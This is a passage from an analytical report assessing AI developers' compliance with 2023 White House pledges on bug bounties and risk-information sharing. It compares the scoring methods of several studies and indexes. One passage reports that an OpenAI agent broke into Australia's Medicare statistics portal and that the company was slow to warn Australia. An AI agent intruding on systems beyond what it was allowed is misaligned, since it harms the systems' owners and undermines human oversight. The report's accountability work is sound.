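- Palantir's bounties did not mention AI.
- Salesforce had a bounty meant to prevent cyberattacks that use AI, but did not specify that its own AI systems were in scope.

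Apple and Cohere can reasonably complain. In Apple's case, the pledge refers to "AI systems", and a server built to run AI models is arguably part of one. Apple had also signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence. Cohere never promised to describe its bounty in public, and a private bounty can satisfy the pledge.

Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI could also point to their part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a 2023 contest in which outsiders attacked several developers' models. Wang and colleagues counted this toward the commitment on testing models, but contests also count under commitment 4. If all these cases counted, thirteen companies would pass instead of eight. Counting these four would stretch the wording, though, because they joined a contest and the pledge was to establish one.

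### Information sharing: sixteen, two or none

The result for commitment 2 depends almost entirely on what "work toward information sharing" means. On the narrow reading, all sixteen companies pass, because all had joined the consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. If a company must share information with both governments and other companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic pass. If there must also be evidence of a specific private exchange with another company, none passes.

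The figure for sharing with companies appears to be wrong. Wang and colleagues give Scale AI the point in their summary table but deny it in their detailed notes, because Scale AI's partnerships are commercial and don't mainly serve safety. Only the notes give a reason for the score, so the correct count is probably eight companies, or 50%, instead of nine.

Six of those eight got the point for belonging to the FMF. The scoring rules required companies to share information that wasn't already public. The cutoff for evidence was 31 December 2024, three months before the FMF announced its members' sharing agreement. Its earlier briefings on published work wouldn't qualify. The scorers relied on the FMF's general statement that it facilitates sharing, so the six companies got credit for having a channel before anyone could show that private information was being shared through it.

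Someone scoring the same six companies today would have more reason to award the point, because the FMF has since reported that its members share jailbreaks.

The other two, IBM and Salesforce, got the point for belonging to the AI Alliance, another industry group. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the scoring. Neither company got the separate point for belonging to a forum that shares sensitive information about risks, and if the AI Alliance doesn't share such information, membership can't show that a company does. The scorers also denied Adobe and Inflection credit for belonging to similar groups, because they saw no sign that members exchanged anything private.

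Stability AI's point for a forum that shares risks is weak for a different reason. The scorers gave it because the company had made commitments about sharing information on child sexual abuse material, so they treated one promise as evidence that the company had kept another. The company may well have shared this information.

The scorers were much stricter about information sharing with governments. They gave no credit for selling AI to a government, answering questions in the US Senate or replying to the UK government before a summit, because they wanted a lasting channel for non-public information. OpenAI and Anthropic qualified through their 2024 testing agreements with CAISI. The agreements that Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed in 2026 would raise the number of qualifying companies from two to four.

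Wang and colleagues also found that the six FMF members had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other companies. This is partly circular, because FMF membership alone earned two of the four points for information sharing. But those two points add less than 7 percentage points to the overall score, so most of the gap must come from other things the members did or published.

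### Missing evidence and broken promises

A zero means that the scorers found no public document good enough to earn the point. Wang and colleagues say that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing any evidence. Eight companies scored zero on outside reporting, but these scores can't establish that they broke their promise.

A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise if a company that kept the promise would have told the public. If a chip maker lists every product its bounty covers and its AI models aren't on the list, outsiders have good reason to think it doesn't pay for reports of flaws in those models. Now suppose an office software company sends a rival an encrypted warning about a jailbreak, under a confidentiality agreement. It would also score zero, but outsiders could conclude almost nothing from that, because neither company would have announced the warning.

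Bounties are closer to the first case. A company that wants reports from strangers has to tell them where to send reports, which is why Wang and colleagues found the low scores surprising. A zero is therefore fairly good evidence that a company had no open bounty for AI at the end of 2024, but weaker evidence that it had no private one, as Cohere's case shows.

Information sharing is closer to the second case. A company may need the recipient's agreement before it can reveal what it told a government or a competitor. A score of zero for sharing with governments is therefore weak evidence that the company told them nothing.

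To prove a breach of commitment 4 on the narrow reading, someone would have to show that a company had no bounty, contest or prize, public or private, for finding AI flaws. The company could admit this, or a former employee or an official inquiry could establish it. A breach of commitment 2 would be harder to prove, because a company that has shared nothing can say it is still working toward sharing.

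Still, outsiders need not assume that a silent company is complying. Salesforce could clear up the doubt about its bounty with one sentence in the rules. Cohere could say, without naming participants, whether its private program covers its models. Wang and colleagues argue that companies could probably disclose at least some of this without harming their finances, reputation or security. A company that could disclose this with so little effort or risk but stays silent for years is to blame for any doubt about its compliance.

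Companies' own claims need the same care. Salesforce cited its bounty as evidence that it encourages outside reporting, but the scorers disagreed. Meta said it had met the information-sharing pledge (commitment 2) by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The scorers rejected that argument too, and gave Meta its points for joining the FMF instead. The pledge's wording partly supports Meta, since it doesn't require the information to be private, and published reports reach companies and governments. But commitment 6 already covers published reports, so commitment 2 would add little if publication also satisfied it.

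A company may clearly meet a pledge without having changed anything because of it, which is partly why Wang and colleagues wanted companies to report their progress.

### Two reviews from July 2024

In the MIT Technology Review article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, Heikkila (2024) asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment. Six answered, and Inflection didn't. Outside researchers commented on the replies.

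Wang and colleagues write that the survey found companies had taken some technical steps, such as testing their models by attacking them and marking AI-generated content, but found less evidence of progress on sharing information and on flaw reporting by outsiders. The researchers' own scores broadly agree, although the survey covered fewer companies and did not score them.

The two methods miss different things. A company can tell a journalist about a private program, but it can also leave out whatever makes it look bad. Public documents are easier for others to check, but they omit anything a company hasn't published. The evidence was weak on the same two pledges under both methods, which makes it less likely that the finding comes from the choice of method. Still, both methods depend mostly on what the companies say about themselves, so they could share the same errors.

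A company that didn't answer the survey may still have acted on its pledges. Inflection didn't answer, but it had described its closed bounty in a 2023 document, which earned it a point in the later study.

Another first-anniversary review, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, called adherence "patchy" and questioned whether self-regulation was working.

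### Grades from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the full scoring with evidence from after 2024. The closest substitute is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in July using evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas. Two areas overlap with the pledges: risk assessment, which includes bug bounties, and information sharing, which includes reports of serious incidents to governments and other companies.

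| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D |
| xAI | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

Only the first four companies signed the White House commitments, directly or through a parent company. Z.ai (then called Zhipu.ai), xAI and Mistral made similar promises in Seoul.

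The grades in both columns cover too much to show whether a company kept its pledges. Bounties are one of six indicators under risk assessment, which also covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Incident reporting is one of ten under information sharing. The others include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's survey. If all ten counted equally, a company with an A on nine of them and an F on incident reporting would still average close to an A-. But the experts chose their own weights, so readers can't tell from a B- what the experts thought of OpenAI's dealings with governments.

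The Future of Life Institute's definition of its bounty indicator fits the broad reading of commitment 4 well. The institute looks for rewards for reporting safety problems "specific to AI model behavior", so a bounty that covers only security holes in a chatbot's website shouldn't count for much. Each company's grade on this indicator alone would have been useful, but the institute publishes grades only for whole areas.

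The institute lists bug bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors" among Meta's strengths. Meta's scope rules are narrower, covering privacy and security problems in its language models. Meta may have expanded its program, or the institute may have had particular security flaws in mind. The institute's summary doesn't specify the risks or the rewards.

The institute also recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses one of the company's own risk thresholds. This would let outsiders test part of commitment 2, because it would specify an event after which the company must share information.

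OpenAI's B- is based on evidence the experts received on 3 June, about two weeks before one of OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The grade therefore doesn't reflect OpenAI's long delay in warning Australia, which is among the clearest public evidence of how the company shares risk information.

Like the earlier scorers, the Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true. But it used a wider range of evidence, including investigative journalism and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The survey's four headings cover whistleblowing, outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. None is specifically about warning competitors or governments of flaws.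 Five of the eight companies graded in the previous edition, in December 2025, also answered the survey for that edition, according to Fortune (2025).

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that inspired Wang and colleagues' method, scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about how they build a model, the model itself and how people use it. A company could score well by documenting its training data and computing power without ever telling a competitor about a jailbreak, so the total score is a poor substitute for checking either pledge.

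Companies can also report on themselves through the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme with an 11-point code of conduct. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a comparison of the first reports in September 2025. Whether a company has filed a report is one of the Future of Life Institute's ten information-sharing indicators. Filing makes a company put its practices in writing, in a form others can compare. But the reports are the companies' own accounts, and a company can file one without having warned anyone about a particular flaw.

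### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can read a company's own account of its 2023 pledges only if the company chooses to publish one. Wang and colleagues found such statements from eight of the sixteen companies and singled out Anthropic's as a good model because it listed each commitment next to what the company had done about it.

The table shows what the public can check about each part of the two pledges. Parts marked "broad" apply only under the broad reading.

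| Part of the pledge | What an outsider can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment 4: run a bounty, contest or prize, or add AI to an existing bounty | Published rules, scope and maximum rewards | Private programs that a company hasn't announced, and whom it invites |
| Commitment 4, broad: reward reports of unsafe behavior | Whether the published rules pay for jailbreaks, and on which subjects | How many serious jailbreaks people report, and what participants in private programs find |
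| Commitment 4, broad: act on reports | A few totals of rewarded reports, and occasional public notes from CERT/CC | How long fixes take, whether they last, and how many reports get no answer |
| Commitment 4, broad: let people test without fear | The wording of legal protections | Most account suspensions and private legal threats |
| Commitment 2: join a forum | Membership lists | Little that matters for this part |
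| Commitment 2, broad: share risks with other companies | The FMF's general description of its agreement and of what members share | The agreement's text, the number of warnings, who sends them, and what recipients fix |
| Commitment 2, broad: share risks with governments | Which companies have testing agreements, and a few flaws that companies or officials chose to publicize | Which known flaws companies disclose without being asked, and how soon |
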